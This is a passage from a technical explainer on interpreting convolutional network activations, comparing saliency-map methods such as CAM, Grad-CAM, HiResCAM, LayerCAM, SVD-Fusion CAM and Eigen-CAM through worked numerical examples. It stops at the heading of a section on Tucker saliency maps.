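# Explaining a convolutional network's activations: dataset-level decomposition and per-instance saliency maps

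## What activations are, and two questions to ask of them

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, often used on images, that passes its input through a series of layers and applies the same small filters at every position. Its activations are the numbers that units inside the network output for a given image. Most attempts to explain such a network start from its activations, and these explanations come in two kinds. A per-instance explanation accounts for the network's output on one input, usually with a heat map (or saliency map), a grid laid over the image that shows how much each region matters. A dataset-level explanation accounts for what a layer or network does across many inputs, usually with a short list of recurring patterns.

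Convolutional networks lost their dominance in computer vision after 2021, when transformers entered the field, according to *On Hardware-Aware Design and Optimization of Edge Intelligence* (2026). Transformers use attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part directly. Newer convolutional designs with large kernels and updated training have since closed much of the gap, according to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026). Convolutional networks persist mainly where data, power or time is scarce. The review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes the convolutional nnU-Net as the de facto standard for medical segmentation studies, which outline organs and tumours in scans. On small medical image collections, fine-tuned convolutional networks still beat compact transformers in the comparisons collected by *A Leakage-Aware Comparative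 Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026). The YOLO family has led real-time object detection for nearly a decade, according to *YOLOE-26* (2026). Convolutional networks also classify wildlife sounds, using spectrograms as images. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for thousands of species, and *ChiroEcho* (2026) adapts the same architecture to bat calls. *DINOv3* (2025) includes small convolutional models for devices with limited resources, trained to imitate its transformer with 7 billion parameters.

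### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional layer takes in one or more grids of numbers. For the first layer, these are the red, green and blue values of the pixels. The layer has a set of kernels, which are small blocks of learned weights, often 3 × 3. Each kernel slides across the grid, and at each position the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). If there are several input grids, the kernel has one slice per grid, and the layer adds the results from all the slices to produce a single output grid.

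A 3×3 kernel whose columns hold −1, 0 and 1 detects edges that go from dark to bright, from left to right. Over a patch that is dark (0) in its first two columns and bright (1) in its last, the weighted sum is 3. Over the mirror image of that patch it is −3, and over a uniform patch it is 0.

Most layers then add a constant, the bias, and apply a non-linear function to each sum. The usual one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the whole step as max(w · x, 0), where x is the patch of input and w the kernel. The edge detector now outputs 3, 0 and 0 on its three patches. A channel is one learned filter, and its feature map is the grid of its activations over positions in one image.

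ReLU matters later because some methods of factorising activations require them to be non-negative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes this assumption and notes that any architecture with ReLU satisfies it. Some current networks don't, such as ConvNeXt-v2, which uses GELU, a smoother function that lets small negative values through. *AdaDINO* (2026) replaces that GELU with ReLU, but for speed on small devices. It is therefore worth checking a layer's minimum value before factorising it.

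Feature maps are usually smaller than the image. For an input i cells wide, a kernel k cells wide, a border of p zeros on each side, and a kernel that moves s cells at a time, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) rounds up instead, and gets 25 × 25 for a 50 × 50 input with a 3 × 3 kernel and a step of 2, where the formula above gives 24 × 24. Because rounding conventions differ, reading the shape off the stored array is safer than calculating it. Many networks also have pooling layers, which shrink a map further by keeping only the maximum or average of each small window. By the last convolutional layer, the grid is only 7 × 7 in the image classifier GoogLeNet, and 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 in the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep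 Features for Discriminative Localization*, modified to keep more spatial detail.

The region of the image that could affect a cell of that grid, its receptive field, often covers the entire picture in late layers, rather than a neat tile of it. However, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) cites measurements in which most of the influence comes from a much smaller, roughly bell-shaped area. Channels also respond to different things at different depths. In the examples in *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025), early channels respond to edges, grass and fur, and later ones to a dog's head or body.

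Before the output, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, so a layer with 1,024 channels yields 1,024 numbers per image. Lin and colleagues, who proposed this pooling, used one map per category and took its mean directly as the evidence for that category. Zhou and colleagues instead put a linear layer after the pooling. Each class has one weight per channel, and the class score is the weighted sum of the channel means. (They write the pooling as a sum over positions, which on a fixed grid only multiplies every score by the number of cells.) A softmax then converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. "Class score" here always means the number before the softmax.

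Averaging discards position, so a beak gets the same score in the left corner as in the right. This is useful for recognition, but to find out where the evidence was, you have to go back to the maps.

### Three images and 36 numbers

The layer in the following example has a 2 × 2 grid of cells and three channels. A "beak" pattern produces activations in the proportions p = (2, 1, 0) across the channels, and a "water" pattern produces q = (0, 1, 2). Image 1 shows a bird above water, with 2p in the top left cell and q in both bottom cells. Image 2 shows a bird alone, with 2p in the top right cell. Image 3 shows water alone, with q in both bottom cells. The "bird" score is the weighted sum of each channel's average over the four cells, with weights (1, 1, 0).

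| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Top right | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Bottom left | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Bottom right | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Channel means | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| Bird score | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Image 3 contains no bird but still scores 0.5, because water activates channel 2, which has a positive weight. Water is a spurious cue in this example, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not part of the object being recognised. It predicts the label because birds are often photographed near water.

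The activations of one image form a block with three axes: height, width and channel. The values at one position form a channel vector, such as (4, 2, 0), which Kim and colleagues call a pointwise feature vector. The values in one channel form a feature map; channel 2 in image 1 has 2 and 0 in its top row and 1 and 1 in its bottom row. Stacking the blocks of N images gives a four-way array with axes for image, height, width and channel. In the example its shape is 3 × 2 × 2 × 3, so it has 36 numbers, 12 of them non-zero. Real arrays are far larger. The layer in *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* has 100 channels, so a batch of 200 images at 25 × 25 positions fills 12.5 million entries.

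Channels can't always be labelled with a single meaning. Channel 2, for example, responds to both beaks and water. Kim and colleagues describe such mixed responses as common in trained networks, and treat the direction of the whole channel vector as the better unit of meaning. In the example, the directions p and q separate the two patterns cleanly, which no labelling of the individual channels could do. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues cite a count in which 193 of the 512 channels in one layer of VGG, an older image classifier, had no interpretation.

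### Where, and which patterns

For a single image, one can ask where the evidence for a class lay. This is easy to calculate for image 1, because the score is a sum of contributions from each cell. The top left cell contributes (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5 to the bird score, and each bottom cell contributes 0.25. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, extends this kind of calculation to networks with more complex final layers.

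Such an answer gives amounts for places in the image but does not identify what the network detected there. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show three faces that a network sorted into age groups. The heat maps are much the same, all marking the eye region. But when the researchers traced the relevant channels, they attributed the predictions to different features: large irises and round eyes for the youngest group, visible eyebrows and more white of the eye for the middle one, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest.

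Their other example is a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker. The heat map was strongest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape mattered. They add that heat maps for birds highlight the head or upper body for almost any species. Yet the single most relevant feature for this prediction was a dotted texture, which they located on the torso. A heat map sums the relevance of all features at each location, so several modestly relevant features on the head can together outweigh one highly relevant feature elsewhere.

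The other question is which patterns the layer uses across the whole array. In the example, the ideal answer is p and q, along with where each occurs and how strongly. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for such patterns after flattening the array into a table, while CP and Tucker decompositions keep the axes separate. Knowing the patterns can help explain a classifier's mistakes. When a standard convolutional classifier labelled an astronaut on the Moon a "shovel", a heat map could only mark a region of the photograph. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) factorised activations and found two patterns that influenced the decision: dirt, which is common in training images of shovels, and ski pants, like those people wear to clear snow from a driveway.

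A list of patterns also has gaps. First, it doesn't show whether the network used a given pattern to make a given prediction. In the example, the activations for beak and for water each sum to 12. The bird scores of the three images sum to 4, but beak contributes 3 and water only 1, because the bird weight on water's strongest channel is zero. Achtibat and colleagues make the same objection to explaining a channel by the images that activate it most, because high activation does not always mean the channel is useful to the prediction. Answering the "use" part of the question therefore requires a separate test, such as ablation, which removes a component and measures how the output changes.

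A person also has to name the patterns a decomposition returns, for example by looking at the images and deciding that (2, 1, 0) means "beak". The list of patterns depends on the images in the collection. If the collection had held only image 1, the decomposition could not have shown that beaks and water can occur separately. This dependence is one reason to say "dataset-level" rather than the more common "global", which *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) reserves for explanations of the entire model. Kim and colleagues also ask how successive layers assemble these patterns from simpler ones, a question that neither a heat map nor a factorisation of one layer addresses.

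### Faithful, reliable, plausible

Suppose we have two heat maps for image 1. One marks only the beak, and the other gives the beak three quarters of the weight and the water one quarter. The second is correct, but most people would prefer the first because it looks like what a good bird detector should rely on.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction, which can be tested by checking how well it matches what the output depends on. They argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor does better performance by users prove that an explanation is faithful.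 They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight would be unfaithful.

Recent work on image classifiers supports the separation. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, warn that a sharp heat map can be unfaithful and that a faithful one can expose an unwanted shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports controlled experiments that used explanations to guide training when the network could rely on a shortcut. Objectives that constrained the explanations directly improved plausibility most, but the largest gains in robustness came mainly from a different objective. More plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on the shortcut, or vice versa. A heat map confined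 to the object is therefore weak evidence that the network is sound.

Faithfulness has no single agreed measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One criterion measures how far the score falls when the highlighted features are removed, and another measures how much of the score remains when only those features are kept. If an image contains two birds and either is enough for a full score, a map that marks one bird fails the first test, because the other bird keeps the score up, but passes the second. Shanklin and colleagues keep the notion of faithfulness but hold that the general requirement leaves choices open, which whoever runs the test has to justify for the use at hand. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called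 for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes-or-no verdict, because any explanation simplifies the model and some input will always expose the difference.

An explanation is reliable to the extent that it stays the same when something irrelevant changes. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images shifted to run from −1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have identical weights, internal activations and outputs, so their explanations should be identical too. Maps of the plain gradient (how much the score changes for a small change in each pixel) were the same for both networks. Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value differed, because the shift changes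 the pixel values. Integrated gradients, a method that compares the image with a reference image, gave matching maps with a black reference but not with a reference of all zeros. When the shift was a checkerboard pattern, the maps differed even with the black reference. The network was small and fully connected, but a uniform shift can be cancelled in a convolutional filter in the same way, except at borders padded with zeros.

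A decomposition should not depend much on the algorithm's random seed or on which thousand images were sampled. If a "water" pattern appears with one seed but splits into two other patterns with the next, it is a poor basis for a claim about the network. But stability alone does not make a method useful, because a method that returned the same heat map for every image would be perfectly reliable.

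## Making a heat map for one image with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives each channel of a layer a weight for the chosen class, adds up the weighted feature maps and lays the result over the image. It grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. CAM reads its channel weights straight off that linear layer. If Aₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and wₖ is the class's weight for that channel, the map is

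M(p) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p).

Zhou and colleagues pooled by summing and left out the bias, so the values of their map add up to the class score. The same photograph gives a different map for each class. In a picture of a domed building, for example, the "dome" map was strongest on the round upper part and the "palace" map on the flat lower part.

Many networks of that period ended in several fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input. To use CAM on these networks, Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers, add pooling and retrain, which usually lowered classification performance by 1–2%. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) avoided these changes in *Grad-CAM* by replacing the classifier's weights with gradients. The gradient for an activation is the rate at which the class score changes as that activation changes, and standard software can calculate it for any differentiable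 network.

### The procedure

1. Choose the output to explain, usually the class score y, and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. Run the image through the network and store the layer's activations Aₖ(p).
3. Run a backward pass from y to get the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(p) for every channel and position.
4. Average each channel's gradients over the Z positions to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂y/∂Aₖ(p).
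5. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and replace negative totals with zero: L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p)).
6. Enlarge this small grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells.
7. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and lay it over the image as colours.

In the three-image example, the bird score is the mean of channel 1 plus the mean of channel 2. Raising one activation in either channel by 1 raises that channel's mean by 0.25, so the gradient is 0.25 at every position in channels 1 and 2, and 0 throughout channel 3. Averaging each channel's gradients gives the weights (0.25, 0.25, 0). For image 1, these weights reproduce the contributions calculated earlier, 1.5 in the top left cell and 0.25 in each bottom cell, which sum to the bird score of 2.

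CAM uses the weights (1, 1, 0) directly and gives 6, 0, 1 and 1, which is the same map multiplied by 4. The two methods agree in this way on every network with global average pooling followed by one linear layer, provided the map comes from the layer just before the pooling. The score there is y = Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p), plus any bias, so the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position. Its average is therefore also wₖ/Z, and rescaling the map removes the factor of 1/Z. Any remaining difference comes from ReLU, which the original CAM formula does not include. On other networks, CAM is undefined, and a Grad-CAM map need not sum to the score.

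The bottom cells are the useful part of the map for image 1 because they show the spurious cue. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find such a cue in a real classifier. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using images from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps were strongest on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses, the retrained network reached 90%.

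### Which score and which layer

Selvaraju and colleagues took gradients of the score before the softmax, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) found implementations that use the probability after the softmax. The two methods can give different maps. Suppose the example network also has a "boat" class, with channel weights (−1, 0, 1). For image 1, each bottom cell adds 0.25 to the bird score and 0.5 to the boat score, while the beak cell adds 1.5 to the bird score and subtracts 1 from the boat score. If these are the only two classes, the gradient of the bird probability is proportional to the gradient of the bird score minus the boat score. The beak cell contributes 2.5 to that difference and each bottom cell contributes −0.25, so ReLU removes the water from the map. A pre-softmax map thus explains why the bird score was 2, while a post-softmax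 map explains why it was higher than the boat score.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the general result that Grad-CAM on a probability combines the pre-softmax maps of all the classes, subtracting the other classes' maps from the target's. On a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the pre-softmax map for "tiger cat" highlighted the dog, but the post-softmax map did not. The paper treats this highlight as an error, but it is one only if the dog did not raise the "tiger cat" score, and we can't tell that from the picture alone.

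One drawback of using probabilities is that their gradients shrink when the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient contains the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the probability P is 0.5 but about 0.0001 when P is 0.9999. Rescaling a map cancels this factor unless the numbers become too small to store accurately, but before rescaling, the values of two maps depend heavily on the network's confidence in each case. Using the difference between two pre-softmax scores avoids the problem. Eshghi and colleagues describe a recent variant, Finer-CAM, that explains why one class scores higher than a similar reference class.

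Grad-CAM can also explain outputs other than classes. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs, and asked the network the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

The choice of layer affects both what the map responds to and its resolution. Late layers respond to objects and their parts but have coarse grids. On a 7 × 7 grid over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and the smooth outline of a hot region comes from interpolation. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues found that GoogLeNet had a top-5 localisation error of 49.3% with its original 7 × 7 grid and 43.0% after they modified it to 14 × 14, although the original was the better classifier. Earlier layers have finer grids, but when Selvaraju and colleagues tried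 them, Grad-CAM maps located the object progressively worse, because shallow layers respond to local details that many classes share.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when the last layer is too coarse. An object that covers a fraction ρ of the image occupies about ρ × H × W cells of an H × W grid. The peak of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a cell, so if a very small object falls between centres, no choice of channel weights can put the peak on it. The paper argues that an object should cover at least two cells in each direction, or about four in total, and recommends adding a map from a layer with a finer grid when it covers fewer. On a 7 × 7 grid, an object that fills 5% of the image occupies about 2.5 cells and needs the finer layer, while one that fills 20% occupies almost 10 and does not.

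Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested the rule on brain scans with a network whose last grid was 8 × 8. Pituitary tumours occupied 0.9 cells on average, and the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of scans. For meningiomas, which occupied 3.0 cells, the figure was 46.9%. But for gliomas, which occupied 2.5 cells, it was only 9.4%, so size alone cannot explain the results. They suggest that the classifier may use the swelling around a glioma, which lies outside the annotated outline. If so, even a map that accurately shows what the classifier used should peak outside that outline.

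### What ReLU and rescaling hide

Selvaraju and colleagues applied ReLU to keep only the regions that support the class, because they expected negative values to belong to other objects in the image. Without ReLU, their top-1 localisation error rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. This result supports using ReLU to find objects, but it doesn't show that the negative values are unimportant to the score.

ReLU can hide evidence against a class, as it does in the boat map for image 1. Before ReLU, the map is −1 at the top left, 0 at the top right and 0.5 in each bottom cell. These values sum to 0, which is the boat score. ReLU sets the −1 to 0, and rescaling raises the two bottom cells to full brightness. The finished heat map therefore shows strong support for a boat but omits the equally strong evidence against one.

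Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed reversing the sign of the gradients and running the remaining steps as before, which marks regions whose removal would raise the score. For the boat class, this gives 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Keeping the signed map and plotting it in two colours shows both the regions that raise the score and those that lower it.

Rescaling is misleading when someone compares images. The bird maps for images 1 and 3 both have values of 0.25 in their bottom cells. In image 1, where the maximum is 1.5, rescaling reduces these to 0.17, so the water looks faint. In image 3, 0.25 is the maximum, so rescaling raises it to 1, and the water looks as important as the beak did in image 1, although it contributed one sixth as much.

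The raw maximum is also informative. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether maps pointed to the right object, they made one map for each of the network's top five classes and rejected a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. With Grad-CAM, 70.6% of these decisions were correct, against 60.3% for an earlier method. Scaling every map to a maximum of 1 makes such a threshold impossible. For a set of images, it is better to store the unscaled maps, use one colour scale for all of them, and print the class score beside each.

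### Where averaging goes wrong

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions, which is harmless if they are equal but can otherwise make it mark places that lower the score. For example, a network might have one channel with two positions, and a final layer with a separate weight for each position and no bias. If the activations are (2, 2) and the gradients are (3, −1), the score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. Setting the second activation to zero would raise the score to 6, so the second position counts against the class. But Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and returns (2, 2), which shows both positions as supporting the class equally.

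Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw. Because each channel has a single weight, Grad-CAM can stretch or invert a whole feature map but cannot change its sign in one place only. Their replacement, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies gradient by activation position by position:

H(p) = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aₖ(p)) Aₖ(p).

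The result here is (6, −2), which sums to the score and has the right sign at both positions.

HiResCAM guarantees, under three conditions, that each value of H is the exact amount its cell adds to or subtracts from the class score. The map must come from the last convolutional layer, that layer's activations must feed directly into a single fully connected layer, and y must be the raw class score. The score is then a weighted sum of activations plus a bias, and the gradients are the weights. The proof does not apply if the network ends in two or more fully connected layers or the map comes from an earlier layer, and Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for either method in those cases. The guarantee covers only grid cells. Enlarging the map to cover the image's pixels is still an approximation, because a cell's receptive field extends beyond the square it colours.

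To see how much the flaw matters in trained networks, Draelos and Carin modified two standard classifiers, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. They then measured the distance between each map and the true contributions on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, because its map for these modified networks is the list of true contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across the 20 object classes.

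People still tended to find the Grad-CAM maps more convincing. Online workers who saw both maps for the same prediction judged Grad-CAM's more focused on the object for most classes (for dogs, 53% of answers against 26%), and usually judged its highlights bigger and rounder. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the highlight beyond the places the network used, and the extra area often happens to cover more of the object. In chest scans, the highlight spread to the wrong places. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs for the same network and scan.

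Many common networks, including ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet in their standard forms, end in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. For these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer. HiResCAM is a better choice than Grad-CAM when one fully connected layer follows the feature maps without pooling. VGG has several fully connected layers, and neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is proven to be faithful to such a network, so the map needs testing.

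Some software stores a layer's output before the activation function, which can break the agreement because the gradient then depends on position, even if pooling comes next. With ReLU, for instance, the gradient is wₖ/Z where the stored value is positive and 0 where it is negative. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to such a pre-activation layer in EfficientNet, which also ends in pooling, and the two methods gave different maps. Storing the values after the activation function avoids this problem.

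Using position-by-position gradients also doesn't remove a broader limitation. Eshghi and colleagues point out that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change, which can differ from how much a feature contributed. If later layers have saturated, so that more of a feature no longer raises the score, the gradient can be zero even though removing the feature completely would change the prediction.

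### Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and SVD-Fusion CAM

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses images that contain several objects of the same class. In the paper's illustration, three channels respond to three parts of the evidence and cover 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller patterns almost vanish from the map. Grad-CAM++ instead computes each channel's weight as a weighted sum of its positive gradients, with coefficients derived from higher derivatives of the exponential of the score. In the illustration, suitable coefficients give all three channels equal weight.

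Grad-CAM++'s elaborate coefficients may make little difference. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found weak points in the derivation, including numerical instability, and showed that Grad-CAM++ behaves almost exactly like Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. This simplified version still has the averaging flaw. For gradients of (3, −1), it averages 3 and 0 to get 1.5 and returns (3, 3), which again marks the harmful position as support.

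LayerCAM treats each position separately. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed it to produce usable maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids, and they combine these maps with ones from later layers. Eshghi and colleagues describe it as using only the positive gradients at each position, so the single-channel example gives (6, 0). *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) instead applies ReLU only after adding up the channels, which makes the formula identical to HiResCAM followed by ReLU. The results differ when channels conflict. For example, if one channel contributes 6 to a cell and another contributes −5, the first version gives 6 and the second gives 1. Anyone reporting a LayerCAM map should therefore check which version their software uses.

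Finer maps can also be less stable. Zimmermann and Loho compared methods on VGG-16 and measured how much each map changed when the image changed slightly. LayerCAM scored 2.7 at a middle layer and 5.5 near the input, while Grad-CAM++ at the last layer scored 0.4.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* puts Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the two ends of one family of methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues arrange the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, so a channel has the same weight at every position, while HiResCAM uses the table unchanged. For the methods in between, they apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of terms in order of strength. Each term is the product of one spatial pattern and one set of channel weights. They add up the strongest k terms and multiply the sum by the activations, position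 by position, which gives HiResCAM when every term is kept.

In an example with two channels and two positions, all the activations are 2, and the gradients are (3, 0) in channel 1 and (0, 1) in channel 2. Grad-CAM gives (4, 4) and HiResCAM gives (6, 2). Keeping only the strongest term, which contains only the gradient of 3, gives (6, 0). This map is more concentrated, but it omits a real contribution of 2 at the second position.

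Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that their version approximates the gradient table at least as well as any other table built from k such terms, and that Grad-CAM's table is never a better approximation than their one-term version. HiResCAM has no error by this measure. On real images, the strongest term accounted for only 30–35% of the table's squared size, and the first five accounted for 63–69%. Dropping the rest made the maps less faithful to the gradients but more concentrated on the annotated objects.

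The "fusion" in the name means averaging maps from two layers with different grids. In the brain scans, this put the map's peak inside the tumour far more often. On photographs, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points where the object filled less than 5% of the image, but by only 1 point where it filled more than about a third. The improvement required separate weights at each position. When the researchers fused layers using a method with one weight per channel, like Grad-CAM, accuracy on the brain scans fell slightly.

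The table shows each method's result for the single-channel example, after ReLU and rescaling, and the share of images in which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found the map's peak inside the annotated target.

| Method | Activations (2, 2), gradients (3, −1) | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (1, 1) | 19.9% | 89.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | (1, 1) | 23.6% | 88.2% |
| LayerCAM | (1, 0) | 30.7% | 84.8% |
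| HiResCAM | (1, 0) | 25.4% | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | (1, 0) | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | (1, 0) | 43.3% | 94.7% |

These percentages measure agreement with annotations on two networks from one family, and the comparison ran LayerCAM on the last layer instead of the earlier layers it was designed for. A high percentage can also be misleading, since LayerCAM came second on the brain scans even though its maps barely changed when a sanity check replaced the classifier's final weights with random numbers. On photographs, HiResCAM did at least as well as SVD-Fusion CAM in deletion tests. The two-layer version is worth the extra computing time for a small target, as it took about 3% longer than Grad-CAM. HiResCAM remains the right choice for an exact account of the score in a network that meets its conditions.

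All of these maps depend on the class through the gradients of its score. Eigen-CAM decomposes the activations instead, so it produces the same map for every class.

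## Decomposing the activations of a single image

Eigen-CAM applies matrix decomposition to the activations of a single image, so it produces a per-instance explanation. Matrix decomposition is also commonly used to summarise large collections, but it gives a dataset-level explanation only if its input contains the activations of many images.

### Eigen-CAM

Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, proposed a map that needs no gradients and no class score:

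1. Run the image through the network and store the activations of the last convolutional layer.
2. Flatten them into a table A with one row per position and one column per channel. A 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels gives 49 rows and 2,048 columns.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) of A and take its first set of channel weights, v₁.
4. Multiply each row by v₁ and add up the products, which gives one number per position.
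5. Put these numbers back on the grid, enlarge it and rescale it.

SVD-Fusion CAM applies the same decomposition to gradients. In symbols,

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where uᵢ is the spatial pattern of each term, vᵢ its channel weights and the singular value σᵢ its strength. All the u's and v's have length 1, the u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. No other single product of a spatial pattern and a set of channel weights approximates the table better than the first term. The Eigen-CAM map, Av₁, equals σ₁u₁, so it shows where the layer's strongest pattern occurs.

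For image 1 of the three-image example, the rows of the table are (4, 2, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and v₁ is about (0.85, 0.50, 0.16). The beak cell gets 4 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.50 = 4.4, and each water cell gets 0.50 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.8. The resulting map looks much like the Grad-CAM map for "bird", which had 1.5 on the beak and 0.25 on each water cell.

The resemblance arises only because the beak happens to be the strongest pattern in the image. Suppose the network also has a "lake" class with channel weights (0, 0, 1). Grad-CAM for "lake" gives 0.5 on each water cell and 0 on the beak, but the Eigen-CAM map is still 4.4 on the beak and 0.8 on the water. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect how much a region contributes to the class prediction.

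Muhammad and Yeasin present this independence as a strength. When they altered photographs slightly to make the classifier VGG-16 change its answer, the Grad-CAM maps changed and the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost the same. They inferred that the alteration mainly affects the fully connected layers. But the first component can stay the same while weaker ones change, so the maps don't rule out a change in the convolutional layers. An unchanged map also can't explain why the network's answer changed. In another example, VGG-16 classified a photograph as "dogsled" with a probability of 0.54 and "collie" with 0.13. Eigen-CAM marked the collie, which they count as a success, but this doesn't explain why the network answered "dogsled".

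Eigen-CAM did well at finding objects. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its localisation error with VGG-16 was 47.7%, lower than Grad-CAM's 56.5%. With ResNet-101 it was 55.3%, higher than the original CAM's 48.3%. The comparison is uneven because the other methods' figures cover only correctly classified images, while Eigen-CAM's cover all 50,000.

### Centring and signs

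Many implementations centre the table by subtracting each channel's mean over the positions, a step missing from the original formula. According to a comment in the code of AiTLAS, an open-source toolkit for satellite images, the map comes out negative without this step.

A simpler solution to that problem is to flip a negative map, which works if the activations are non-negative and the table is not centred. An SVD does not fix the signs of u₁ and v₁, because reversing both leaves their product unchanged, and under these conditions v₁ can always be chosen without negative entries.

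Centring changes the map. In image 1 every channel has a mean of 1, and the centred map has values of 3.3 on the beak, −0.8 on the empty cell and −1.2 on each water cell. If the software then replaces negative values with zero, it removes the water from the map. If the SVD routine returns the opposite sign, the same step removes the beak and leaves the water and the empty cell marked.

Such reversals are common. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested a version of their gradient decomposition that keeps only one set of channel weights, and compared its sign with the direction of the average gradient. The routine returned the wrong sign for every brain scan and 90.7% of the photographs. When using an SVD-based map, it helps to know whether the software centres the table and how it chooses the sign.

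### The Tucker Saliency Map

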